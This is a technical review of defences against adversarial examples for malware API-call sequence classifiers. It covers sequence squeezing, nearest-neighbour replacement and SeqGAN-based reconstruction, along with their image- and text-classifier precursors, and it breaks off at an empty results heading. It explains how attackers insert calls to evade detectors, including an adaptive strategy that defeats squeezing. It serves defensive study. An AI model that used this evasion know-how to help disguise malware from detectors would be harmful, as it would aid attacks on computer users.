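# Adversarial Defences for Sequence Classifiers, with Malware API-Call Models as the Main Case

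## How API-call classifiers work and what an attacker can change

Malware detectors based on machine learning come in two broad kinds. A static detector examines a program file's headers, text strings and raw bytes without running it. A dynamic detector examines what the program does while it runs, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated machine that records behaviour. Malware authors can easily encrypt or repack a file, which changes most of what a static detector examines. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trident* that changing the behaviour is much harder, because the program still has to do its damage.

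A common way to record a program's behaviour is to list its API calls, which are requests to operating system functions for tasks such as opening a file or a network connection. The ordered list of calls from one run is the program's trace. A model that labels traces malicious or benign is a sequence classifier, as is a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Like other neural networks, it is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel them. In this case, an adversarial example is malware that the classifier labels benign because the malware's author has added a few well-chosen calls.

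Researchers first studied such inputs, and defences against them, in image recognition. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest comparison of defences for API-call models. It tests six methods on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues believed it was the first paper on the problem. A shorter version, *Sequence Squeezing* (2021), appeared at the neural-network conference IJCNN.

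### From sandbox run to verdict

To analyse an unknown Windows program, Rosenberg and colleagues run it for two minutes on Windows 8.1 in Cuckoo Sandbox, a widely used malware analysis system that records each API call in a report. Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show a typical entry from a similar sandbox in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*. The entry contains the name of the call, LdrGetProcedureAddress (which looks up a function inside a loaded library), and its arguments: the library's name and memory address, the name of the function wanted, an ordinal number, and the address where the function was found.

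The classifiers in the main study use only the name of each call, which discards a lot of information. In the data of Qu and colleagues, memory addresses alone were nearly as numerous as call names and integers combined. Speed is part of the reason for using only names. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper whose data and classifiers the 2019 study reuses, cites a finding that intrusion detectors run four to ten times slower when they check arguments.

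The remaining trace is a string of symbols from an alphabet of 314 call types, the number that Cuckoo recorded in this data. It averages about 100,000 calls and sometimes runs to millions, which is too long to train on in one piece. The researchers therefore split it into windows of 140 calls and padded short traces with an empty symbol. Using windows of 1,000 calls instead made no difference to accuracy.

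One-hot encoding then turns each call into a vector of 314 entries, with a 1 in the position for that call type and 0s everywhere else. A window therefore contains 140 × 314 = 43,960 numbers, of which at most 140 are ones. The encoding does not capture which calls are similar. GetUserNameA and GetUserNameW are two variants of the same function, yet their vectors are as far apart (a distance of √2) as those of GetUserNameA and DeleteFileW. An embedding, a vector learned from the contexts in which a call occurs, places calls with similar uses close together.

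The network reads the window call by call and returns a score between 0 and 1, which yields a label of malicious or benign. If any window is labelled malicious, the whole trace is too. This rule is meant to catch malicious code that someone has planted inside a legitimate program, where it may account for only a small part of the run. But it also means that the network must make very few errors. A trace of 100,000 calls has about 714 windows, so if errors in different windows were independent, keeping false alarms below 1% of benign programs would require the network to mislabel no more than about one benign window in 70,000. Windows from the same program resemble each other, so the real requirement is milder. To evade detection, an attacker has to change the label of every window the network flags.

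### The LSTM and its rivals

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector $h_t$ that it updates at each call $x_t$ from the call itself and the previous state $h_{t-1}$. After the last call, an output layer turns the state into the score. In the plain version the training signal fades or explodes as it travels back through many steps, so the network learns little from calls early in the window. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three "gates" whose values lie between 0 and 1:

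$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state. The network computes all three gates from the current call and the previous hidden state. Because the cell state changes by addition, information from the fifth call can still affect the score at the 140th. The LSTM in the main study has one layer of 128 units. In the standard design, that gives about 227,000 trainable weights, which is very small by present standards.

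Rosenberg and colleagues chose recurrent networks because the hidden state serves as a memory of context, while a convolutional network (CNN) slides short filters along the sequence, each covering only neighbouring calls. Newer results from Qu and colleagues do not support that preference. They trained three architectures to tell several types of malware and benign software apart, using traces of 1,024 calls with their arguments. The CNN had the highest F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) at 99.02%, followed by the LSTM, a recurrent network, at 98.65% and the transformer at 96.93%. Their explanation is that classification depends heavily on short, local patterns of calls.

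A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, compares every position in the input with every other at once instead of reading in order. Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Malformer*, consider this well suited to malware because related pieces of code can lie far apart, though their own detector reads program files, not traces. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes Nebula, a transformer that reads network and file operations from sandbox logs. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) mentions a hybrid in which an LSTM handles the order of system calls and a transformer handles the long-range links. Andam, Shaaban and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured State Space Sequence Model for Multi-Class Classification of Malware*, tested a state space model, a recent alternative for long sequences.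 They used 71 static file features that they had to project into an artificial sequence, so we can infer little about traces from their test.

Some recent systems don't use a trained sequence model. Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model from Google, complete sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign programs. It caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, which is too many for practical use. The researchers then had the model write detection rules that they could check against known benign files.

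At the other extreme, Fellicious and colleagues ignore the order of calls in *Malware Detection based on API calls* (2025) and count how often each one occurs. Merilehto (2026), in *Malware Detection based on API Calls*, reproduced the method with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, and obtained an F1 score of 0.87. He treated benign programs as the class to find, and his model recognised 83.4% of them, so it raised a false alarm on about one benign program in six. Counting protects against reordered calls but not against added ones, which change the counts.

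The LSTM of 2019 is one of several reasonable designs, as it was at the time. In results that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2017, a random forest reached 98.90% accuracy, compared with 98.26% for an LSTM. Other classifiers share the LSTM's weakness. In the same experiments, altered traces prepared using a small recurrent network evaded a CNN every time, the random forest 99.44% of the time, and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, 70.90% of the time.

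### Why image defences do not fit, and what the attacker may do

An image is a fixed-size grid of numbers, and a defender can round off its colours, blur it or add a little noise without changing what it shows. These methods don't work on a trace of API calls because the calls are discrete, so there is no function slightly different from WriteFile to put in its place. Resizing a program's behaviour to fit the classifier, as one would crop a photograph, would probably break the program.

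Insertion can also make the usual measure of change misleading. Changing one pixel in an image doesn't move the others, but adding one call at the start of a window shifts every later call by one place and pushes the last one into the next window. A position-by-position comparison may then find 140 differences, although the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, is only 2. Methods based on the straight-line distance between two inputs can therefore treat a small change as a large one. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an input, from their comparison because they considered its guarantee, which is stated for straight-line distance, to make little sense for sequences.

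Unlike an attack on an image classifier, an attack on a malware classifier has to keep the program working. Removing a call can break the malware, since a program that never opens a file can't write to it later. The usual threat model in this field is therefore the insertion-only attack, which adds calls to the trace without removing or changing any. This threat is realistic, as Rosenberg and colleagues showed in 2017 when they reran 18,000 altered malware samples in the sandbox and found that every one still made its original calls in the original order, with the same return values.

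Besides inserting calls, an attacker can replace a group of calls with a different group that has the same effect, or leave the calls alone and change their arguments. The 2017 paper lists both attacks but sets them aside as too inflexible to disguise arbitrary malware. An attacker with one particular program to hide may not need that generality, and a defence tested only against insertions has not been shown to stop either attack.

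The attacker's problem is a constrained search. Write $x$ for a trace that the classifier $f$ labels malicious, $r$ for a set of extra calls with their positions, and $x \oplus r$ for the trace after insertion. The attacker looks for

$$\min_r |r| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x \oplus r) = \text{benign}, \quad x \oplus r \in D$$

where $|r|$ is the number of added calls and $D$ is the set of traces that a working version of the program could produce. Under the insertion-only model, $x$ must survive inside $x \oplus r$ as a subsequence, with all its calls present and in order.

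Trying every combination of inserted calls is impractical. A single insertion into a window offers 140 positions and 314 call types, or about 44,000 choices, and the number multiplies with each further call. Gradients make the search manageable. A gradient measures how fast the score changes as each input number changes, which shows the direction towards "benign". Because calls are discrete, the attacker cannot take a small step in that direction and must choose a real call that roughly matches it.

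The standard attacks differ in how the attacker obtains gradients. A white-box attacker computes them from the target classifier itself. A black-box attacker has no access to the target's internals, so they compute gradients from a substitute model trained on the target's outputs and rely on transferability, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool another. An adaptive attacker knows both the classifier and the defence, which is a far harder test for every method in the main study. Rosenberg and colleagues allow all these attackers unlimited queries but no influence over training. They ignore benign programs altered to look malicious, since nobody gains from that.

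The researchers give two reasons for an attacker to keep $|r|$ small, even though no human will read a trace of 100,000 calls. Malware has to work quickly (ransomware, for example, tries to encrypt the important files before anyone can switch off the machine), and a flood of pointless calls may itself look abnormal. These reasons are sensible, but they don't set a firm limit on $|r|$, which matters for defences that rely on changes being small.

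### The main study: data and undefended results

Rosenberg and colleagues began with 500,000 files, half of them malware, with equal numbers of ransomware, worms, spyware and other types. They labelled the files using VirusTotal, an online service that scans a file with more than 60 security products. They counted a file as malicious if at least 15 products flagged it and benign if none did, and dropped the rest. This keeps the labels reliable but removes the files on which detectors disagree, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

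They also excluded malware that tries to detect the sandbox, and traces of 15 calls or fewer, because a program that detects the sandbox and quits leaves a harmless-looking record. About 400,000 files remained. The training files are six months older than the test files, based on when VirusTotal first recorded them, and a fifth of the malware families occur only in the test set. Both choices make the test more like real use, where a detector has to classify programs newer than its training data.

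Because of hardware limits, the researchers trained on only 54,000 samples, a sixth of the training data they had prepared. They used 6,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing, still with equal numbers of malware and benign programs.

Their attacks may add up to 93 calls to each 140-call window, leaving room for as few as 47 original calls. The researchers tested several recurrent classifiers but report detailed results only for the LSTM, saying the others behaved the same. Against the undefended LSTM, the white-box attack succeeded in 100% of cases and the black-box attack in 99.99%, even though the black-box attacker started from only 70 samples. Inserting calls at random succeeded in 22.97% of cases, averaged over five runs.

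The random attack lengthened the trace by about 50%, while the gradient-based attacks added almost no calls. The 2019 paper puts their additions at 0.0005% of the trace, citing the 2017 experiments, but in the 2017 table that figure is for the CNN. The figure for the LSTM is 0.0017%, or about two calls in a trace of 100,000. Evasion evidently depends on which calls the attacker adds and hardly at all on how many, and the allowance of 93 calls per window is far more than an attack on the undefended classifier requires.

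### How to read the scores

Attack success is the share of malware samples that the classifier labels benign after alteration, counting only those it detected in their original form. For a defended system, Rosenberg and colleagues report the complement, adversarial recall, which is the share of adversarial examples that the defence flags or the classifier still labels malicious. Both outcomes count equally because the system treats a flagged input as malware. Wrongly flagging a benign program therefore adds a false positive, so they also report accuracy and the false positive rate on unaltered programs.

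They do not report the miss rate, the share of unaltered malware that the system labels benign. On balanced data it follows from the other two figures, because each class supplies half of the samples:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate}}{2}$$

The undefended LSTM has an accuracy of 91.81%, an error of 8.19%, and a false positive rate of 0.89%. It therefore misses about 15.5% of malware samples (2 × 8.19 − 0.89), even when no attacker has modified them.

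An appendix to the same paper lists an accuracy of 98.26% for the LSTM and false positive rates between 0.5% and 1% across the classifiers tested. Together, these figures would imply that the LSTM misses only 2.5 to 3% of malware. The authors do not explain the gap between this accuracy and the 91.81% baseline. The 98.26% matches the figure in the 2017 paper and refers to a test set of 36,000 samples, so it probably describes the earlier classifier, which was trained on the full data. The black-box success rate of 99.99% also appears in the 2017 paper. The defences have to be judged against the lower baseline of 91.81%.

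Adversarial recall alone overstates how well a system with such a baseline detects malware, because it leaves out the malware that the classifier misses without any attack. Let $m$ be that miss rate and $R$ the adversarial recall on malware that the classifier would otherwise catch. If every malware author uses the attack, the share of all malware that gets through is $m + (1-m)(1-R)$. With $m$ at 15.5%, a defence that stopped 85% of adversarial examples would still let through about 28% of the malware.

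The small test set also limits how precisely we can rank the defences. It has 6,000 programs, of which 3,000 are benign, so a false positive rate of 0.89% is about 27 programs, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two defences is three programs.

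## Merging similar calls before classification (sequence squeezing)

Sequence squeezing is the only defence in the main study that Rosenberg and colleagues present as entirely new. The idea comes from image recognition. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) began by observing that an image contains far more detail than a classifier needs, so an attacker can make many changes without affecting what the picture shows.

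### Squeezing images

A digital photograph typically stores each colour channel of each pixel as one of 256 values, but people can hardly tell the difference if there are only 16. Xu and colleagues simplify, or "squeeze", the image, for example by rounding the values to fewer levels (bit-depth reduction) or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours (median smoothing). The same classifier labels the original and the squeezed version. On an ordinary image the two predictions should nearly agree. If an attacker has altered the pixels to produce a wrong label, squeezing tends to undo the alterations, and the predictions differ sharply.

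The measure of disagreement is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. With several squeezers $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and a classifier $g$, the largest disagreement counts:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \lVert g(x) - g(s_k(x)) \rVert_1$$

The detector rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues choose a threshold that rejects no more than 5% of a set of legitimate images, so they can build the detector without any examples of attacks.

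"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" tested the defence on up to eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. The defence caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits (MNIST), with false positives at 3.98%. It caught 84.53% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with false positives at 4.93%, and 85.94% on larger photographs (ImageNet), with false positives at 8.33%.

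Rounding removes small changes to many pixels but not large changes to a few, a weakness that matters for API calls. A pixel that an attacker has turned from black to white is still white after rounding. One attack of this kind on MNIST reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, with or without rounding to pure black and white. Median smoothing raised it to 67%, because it replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes single odd pixels.

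Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that other researchers had designed to defeat squeezing. When the goal was to cause any wrong label, it succeeded against the MNIST detector in 68% of attempts, but in only 1% once they limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Malware defenders can't assume that an attacker's changes will be limited in this way. Later, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks could get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

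### How the algorithm merges calls

A defender can't round API calls like numbers, so Rosenberg and colleagues merge calls that programs use in similar ways and give each group a single name.

They first compute an embedding for each of the 314 calls using GloVe, a method from Stanford that derives vectors from how often items occur near one another. Each vector has 32 dimensions. Every call starts as a group of its own. The algorithm finds the two groups whose vectors are closest in straight-line distance and merges them, and the new group's vector is their centre of mass,

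$$w_{\text{merged}} = \frac{n_i w_i + n_j w_j}{n_i + n_j}$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of calls in the two groups. Weighting by size keeps the centre equal to the plain average of all the calls in the group, regardless of the order in which they joined. The algorithm repeats this step until the number of groups falls to a chosen size, which is 157 in the main study.

The algorithm represents each group by the member call whose embedding is closest to the group's centre of mass. The representative must be a real call because the classifier's one-hot input has no position for an average. To squeeze a trace, the defender replaces every call with its group's representative. The trace keeps its length and order, and the classifier needs no retraining.

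Most of the merges that Rosenberg and colleagues list look sensible. CopyFileA, CopyFileW and CopyFileExW, which all copy a file, form one group. Another contains socket and WSASocketA, which both open a network connection point. DecryptMessage and CryptUnprotectData are in the decryption group, and the encryption calls are in a separate group. These two groups could have been merged, since GloVe measures shared context and opposite operations can occur in much the same context.

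### A worked example with six calls

Suppose the vocabulary has six calls, the embeddings have two dimensions instead of 32, and the defender wants three groups. The coordinates are invented.

| Call | Embedding | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| CopyFileA | (0, 0) | CopyFileW |
| CopyFileW | (2, 0) | CopyFileW |
| CopyFileExW | (4, 3) | CopyFileW |
| HttpSendRequestA | (10, 0) | undecided |
| HttpSendRequestW | (10, 3) | undecided |
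| GetCursorPos | (4, 10) | GetCursorPos |

CopyFileA and CopyFileW are closest, at a distance of 2, so they merge first, with their centre at (1, 0). The two HttpSendRequest calls, which send a request to a web server, are 3 apart and merge next, with their centre at (10, 1.5). The smallest remaining distance is 4.24, between CopyFileExW and the centre of the first pair. That pair counts double in the third merge, so the new centre is

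$$\frac{2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (4, 3)}{3} = (2, 1)$$

The merging stops with three groups left. CopyFileW is the closest to its group's centre, at a distance of 1 compared with 2.24 for CopyFileA and 2.83 for CopyFileExW, so it represents all three calls.

The rule fails for the HttpSendRequest pair, because both calls are exactly 1.5 from their centre. This is true of any group of two, whatever the embeddings. If the calls have vectors $a$ and $b$, the centre is their midpoint, and

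$$\left\lVert a - \frac{a+b}{2} \right\rVert = \left\lVert b - \frac{a+b}{2} \right\rVert = \frac{\lVert a - b \rVert}{2}$$

Such pairs are probably common, since the 314 calls fall into 157 groups, an average of two each. The published list includes many, such as DnsQuery_A and DnsQuery_W. It doesn't show how the researchers broke the ties, because it labels these groups with shortened names, such as DnsQuery, that are not among the recorded calls.

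Rosenberg and colleagues use the HttpSendRequest pair as their main example. They explain that malware would prefer HttpSendRequestA, so an attacker switches to HttpSendRequestW, which malware uses less often. Squeezing then turns the call back into HttpSendRequestA, which they say represents the group because it is commonly used. However, their algorithm does not account for how common a call is. Weighting the centre by frequency would achieve what they describe. If HttpSendRequestA were three times as common in the toy example, the centre would move to (10, 0.75) and HttpSendRequestA would be the closer call. Without a rule like this, two teams that implement the published algorithm could get different squeezed traces, and therefore different thresholds and results.

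To test a trace, the defender compares the classifier's scores $f$ for the original $x$ and the squeezed version $s(x)$, and flags the trace if

$$|f(x) - f(s(x))| > 0.18$$

A short malicious trace might be CopyFileA, HttpSendRequestW, GetCursorPos, HttpSendRequestW. If CopyFileW and HttpSendRequestA represent their pairs, the squeezed version is CopyFileW, HttpSendRequestA, GetCursorPos, HttpSendRequestA. The classifier might score the original 0.31, which is benign at the usual cut-off of 0.5, and the squeezed version 0.74. The system would flag the trace because the scores differ by 0.43. A benign program with scores of 0.06 and 0.11 would pass because they differ by only 0.05.

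### The number of groups and the threshold

Rosenberg and colleagues chose 157 groups, half the size of the original vocabulary. With 105 groups (a third), the algorithm began to merge unrelated calls and the classifier's accuracy fell by 7%. With 210 groups (two thirds), the attacker kept too much freedom and adversarial recall fell by 5%. The researchers don't say which attack the recall figure refers to.

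Sequence squeezing is classed as attack-agnostic because a defender can build it without adversarial examples. The algorithm does not need them, but its most important setting, the size of the reduced API-call vocabulary, was chosen partly based on how well it stopped attacks. Half the original size may not be best against a different attack.

The threshold of 0.18 is the largest difference between original and squeezed scores in the training set, so the system flags no training sample. This helps keep the false positive rate low. Feature squeezing allows a 5% false positive rate, which would be far too high for malware detection. On the 3,000 benign test programs, it would permit up to 150 false alarms, while the undefended classifier raises about 27.

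Still, a maximum is a fragile basis for a detector, since a single unusual program can determine it. Adding training data can raise it but never lower it. The researchers trained on a sixth of their available data, so with the same classifier and merges, the full set would have given a threshold of at least 0.18, possibly much higher. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer attacks, even though the defender had more data on normal programs. Setting the threshold at a high percentile of benign programs, such as the 99.9th, would avoid this problem but cause a small, predictable number of false alarms. The study doesn't report this variant.

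### Results against attackers who ignore the defence

The table gives the results for the LSTM, with the attacks on the undefended classifier restated as recall.

| Measure | Undefended | With sequence squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial recall, standard white-box attack | 0% | 86.96% |
| Adversarial recall, black-box attack | 0.01% | 48.57% |
| Adversarial recall, random insertion | 77.03% | 99.14% |
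| Accuracy on unaltered programs | 91.81% | 90.81% |
| False positive rate | 0.89% | 0.99% |

*Sequence Squeezing*, the conference version, states in its summary that the method cut attack effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. This is roughly right for the white-box attack, which still succeeded in 13.04% of cases. But the black-box attack, which a malware author is more likely to be able to carry out, succeeded in 51.43%.

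It seems odd that the attacker with less information does better. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples that fool two different models may be of a different kind from the rest. For example, the inserted calls might be similar in meaning to calls in the original program, so squeezing would change them little. The researchers did not examine the inserted calls and left this question for future work.

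Another possible explanation is that a white-box attack, which follows the gradients of one network, can exploit accidents of that network's training, such as an odd weight on a rarely used variant of a call. Replacing the variant with its representative removes the effect. A black-box attack succeeds only when the inserted calls push both the substitute model and the target towards a benign classification. Such calls are more likely to belong to a group that looks benign as a whole, in which case replacing them with its representative makes no difference. The result for random insertion, whose success rate fell from 22.97% to 0.86%, fits this explanation. Random insertion cannot target features that different networks share, so its successes are probably accidents as well.

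### Which version of the trace supplies the label

The description of the method leaves unclear whether the label for an unflagged trace comes from the original or the squeezed version, but the results make it possible to work this out.

Squeezing lowers accuracy by 1.00 percentage point, or about 60 of the 6,000 test programs. The false positive rate rises by 0.10 points. Half of the test programs are benign, so this accounts for only 0.05 points of the lost accuracy, or three programs. The other 0.95 points, about 57 programs, must come from malware that the undefended classifier caught and the defended system misses. The formula for balanced data gives a rise in the miss rate from 15.49% to 17.39%.

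Flags alone cannot cause this, because a flag can turn a benign verdict into a malicious one but never the reverse. If the system kept the original label and added flags, it would miss the same amount of malware or less. Chance cannot explain it either, because the model and the test programs are the same in both cases. Unflagged traces probably take their label from the squeezed version, though this is inferred and the researchers do not state it. They do describe classifying the squeezed input with the original classifier, which supports the inference. They also mention "the original and the sequence squeezed models" in one place, which could suggest a second network, but they say repeatedly that no retraining takes place.

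If this is correct and the cut-off is 0.5, squeezing causes the classifier to miss only additional malware that was borderline. The score of a newly missed program must fall from above 0.5 to below it, and the drop can be no more than 0.18, so the original score must lie between 0.5 and 0.68.

A defender could avoid the loss by flagging a program if either version looks malicious or if the two scores differ too much. The system would then miss no more malware than the undefended classifier does. Its false positive rate could not exceed 1.88%, the sum of the two rates in the table, and would probably be much lower, because both versions are likely to raise false alarms on many of the same programs. Adversarial recall could not fall, because the change only adds ways to flag a program.

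With its higher miss rate of 17.39%, the defended system would let through about 28% of all malware if every malware author used the white-box attack, and about 60% if every one used the black-box attack.

### Equivalent calls and unrelated calls

There is a mismatch between the argument for sequence squeezing and the attacks in the study. In the HttpSendRequest example, the attacker replaces one call with an equivalent one. Squeezing deals with this perfectly as long as both calls belong to the same group. If $x'$ differs from $x$ only by such replacements, then $s(x') = s(x)$, and the classifier must give the two squeezed traces the same score. But the attacks in the study only insert calls, and an inserted call is still there after squeezing:

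$$s(x \oplus r) = s(x) \oplus s(r)$$

Squeezing may therefore do little to stop an attacker who adds calls that are typical of benign software and unrelated to what the malware does. It halves the number of distinct calls that can appear in the squeezed trace, so inserting one call into a window can produce about 22,000 different results instead of 44,000. That reduction is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can use gradients to guide the search.

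Feature squeezing has the same weakness when it relies on rounding alone. Inserting a call is like turning a black pixel white, and a method that removes small differences can't undo such a large change. Xu and colleagues addressed this with median smoothing, which removes isolated outliers. Sequence squeezing has no equivalent step, since it renames calls but never removes any.

Sequence squeezing stopped 86.96% of the white-box insertion attacks, although this objection alone would suggest that it stops few. The likely reason is that the attack picks whichever call best matches the gradient, whether or not that call is a representative. Squeezing changes the half of the 314 calls that are not representatives. The protection therefore depends partly on the attacker not knowing which calls squeezing will leave unchanged. An attacker who knows can insert only representatives, and the recall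 of 38.76% against an adaptive attack of this type supports the objection. The black-box result also supports it, because about half of those attacks got through without any knowledge of the defence.

The study does not measure how often the inserted calls in successful attacks are already representatives, or how the defence performs against attacks that only replace calls with equivalents, which is the case it was designed for. Both measurements would help to settle the matter.

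### The same idea in text classification

Researchers working on text classifiers developed a very similar defence at about the same time, and it suits their problem better. A common attack on a text classifier replaces words with synonyms, so that a film review keeps its meaning but receives the wrong label. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) maps each cluster of synonyms to a single word before classification.

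Their algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word that has no code yet, it finds up to 10 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the embedding space. If any already have codes, the word takes the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The algorithm then gives the same code to any neighbours that still lack one. Because common words come first, a cluster normally takes its most frequent word as its code, so the method avoids the tie that affects pairs of API calls.

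Wang and colleagues also use GloVe vectors, but first adjust them with counter-fitting, which uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to push words with opposite meanings apart. Ordinary embeddings often place "good" near "bad" because the two words occur in similar sentences. Rosenberg and colleagues do not make this correction for API calls.

The most important difference is that Wang and colleagues train the classifier with the encoder in place, so it learns from the same simplified text it will later label. Sequence squeezing gives simplified traces to a network trained on the full vocabulary, which may explain part of its loss of accuracy. But leaving the network unchanged lets the defender compare its two scores and avoid retraining.

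Wang and colleagues tested convolutional networks, recurrent networks and BERT, an early transformer model, on film reviews, news articles and questions from Yahoo! Answers. For each model and dataset, they used three synonym attacks on 200 texts that the model had classified correctly. They report that the encoder defends effectively against these attacks and barely reduces accuracy on unaltered text.

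The encoder does not remove every substitution, though. If two neighbours of a word already have different codes, the word can share a code with only one of them, and an attacker can replace it with the other to change the classifier's input. Any method that divides a continuous space into separate groups, including sequence squeezing, will leave some similar items in different groups. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) lists two other drawbacks of synonym encoding, the extra stage before training and the fixed set of substitutions, and proposes a more flexible substitution scheme that is part of training.

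*Robust Encodings* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, applies the same principle to spelling errors that an attacker introduces on purpose. A fixed function $\alpha$ maps each sentence to a simpler code, and a classifier $g$ trained on these codes makes the prediction:

$$f_\alpha(x) = g(\alpha(x))$$

A well-chosen $\alpha$ maps all the misspelled versions of a sentence that the attacker could produce to a small number of codes. The defender can then run the classifier on every code. If the label is correct each time, no permitted misspelling can fool the system on that sentence. The defender can therefore measure robustness against the permitted changes exactly, whereas testing with particular attacks shows only that those attacks failed.

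The same check would work for squeezed API traces if attackers could only replace calls with others from the same group, because every altered trace would have the same code as the original. It fails for insertions because one added call can turn a window into about 22,000 different squeezed windows, and two can turn it into more than 200 million. The attacks in the main study are allowed to add as many as 93 calls.

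## Classifying the nearest known or generated sequence instead

Sequence squeezing renames calls but never removes them, so any calls an attacker inserts stay in the trace. A more drastic approach is to discard the suspect sequence and classify the most similar clean sequence instead. If the attacker has changed only a little, that sequence should belong to the same class as the original malware, and the inserted calls no longer affect the result.

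For a classifier $f$, a set $C$ of clean sequences and a distance $d$, the verdict on a trace $x$ is

$$f\Big(\arg\min_{c \in C} d(x, c)\Big)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues tested two versions. In the nearest-neighbour method, $C$ is the training set, and in Defense Sequence-GAN, it is a batch of artificial sequences from two neural networks. Both versions use straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Switching to cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, made no significant difference.

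The nearest-neighbour method needs no extra training, but the LSTM no longer processes the suspect trace. It scores the nearest training sample instead, and that score will usually agree with the sample's known label. The system is therefore close to a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, an old method that gives each input the label of the closest training example. An attack that follows the LSTM's gradients targets a model that never processes the altered trace.

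### Defense-GAN and the problem of discrete output

The generative version comes from image recognition. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator $G$, which turns a random vector $z$ into an artificial sample, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

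In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) train a variant of this network on clean images. To classify a new image $x$, they search for the vector $z$ that minimises $\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$ and give the classifier the reconstruction $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points. Since the generator has learned to produce only clean images, the reconstruction should leave out the attacker's noise.

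In white-box tests, a simple gradient attack cut one classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.7% to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.8%. On small pictures of clothing, the same attack cut accuracy from 93.4% to 10.2%, and the defence restored it to 87.9%. In black-box tests on the clothing pictures, with the same classifier, defence, attack and attack strength, accuracy reached only 47.9% to 58.6%.

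That order should make a defender suspicious. An attacker with full access can always copy what an attacker without it would do, so a defence can't really be stronger against the better-informed one. The white-box attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Samangouei and colleagues explain that it has to trace gradients back through the whole search, which is hard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes an attack that avoids this difficulty by approximating the search when it computes gradients. It succeeded about 50% of the time with moderate changes to the images.

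A GAN is hard to train on API calls. The generator improves by using the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a slight change to the output would make it look more real. This works for a grey pixel, whose value can change slightly, but API calls are discrete, so the gradient doesn't show which call to produce instead. Training is also difficult because the discriminator can evaluate only complete sequences, while the generator has to choose one call at a time.

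Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, solve both problems by treating generation as a series of decisions, as in reinforcement learning. The state is the sequence so far, the action is the next item, and the reward is the discriminator's estimate that the finished sequence is real. To value a choice in the middle of a sequence, they let the generator complete the sequence $N$ times and average the scores:

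$$Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D(Y^{n}_{1:T})$$

Here $Y_{1:t-1}$ is the sequence so far, $y_t$ is the item under evaluation and each $Y^{n}_{1:T}$ is one completed version. The generator's parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1}) \; Q(Y_{1:t-1}, y_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the generator has just produced socket. If completions that continue with connect score 0.6 on average and those that continue with GetCursorPos score 0.1, training favours connect. Training adjusts the generator's probabilities, which are continuous, so no gradient has to pass through the calls themselves. Yu and colleagues first train the generator to predict the next item in real sequences, so that it doesn't start from random output.

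### How Defense Sequence-GAN works

Rosenberg and colleagues trained one SeqGAN on 3,000 benign sequences and another on malicious ones. For every input, each generator produces 200 sequences of 140 calls. The system finds which of the 400 is closest to the input and returns the LSTM's classification of that sequence.

They had also tried three other GANs for discrete data (TextGAN, GSGAN and MaliGAN). They chose SeqGAN because its output came closest, on average, to sequences held back for testing.

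The adaptation loses the most useful part of Defense-GAN, its guided search. Samangouei and colleagues adjust $z$ step by step until the reconstruction resembles the input. SeqGAN has no comparable vector to adjust, so the malware version draws 400 sequences without reference to the input and relies on one being close by chance. There are $314^{140}$ possible windows, a 350-digit number. Real programs use a tiny fraction of them, but 400 is still a very small sample.

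### Results for both versions

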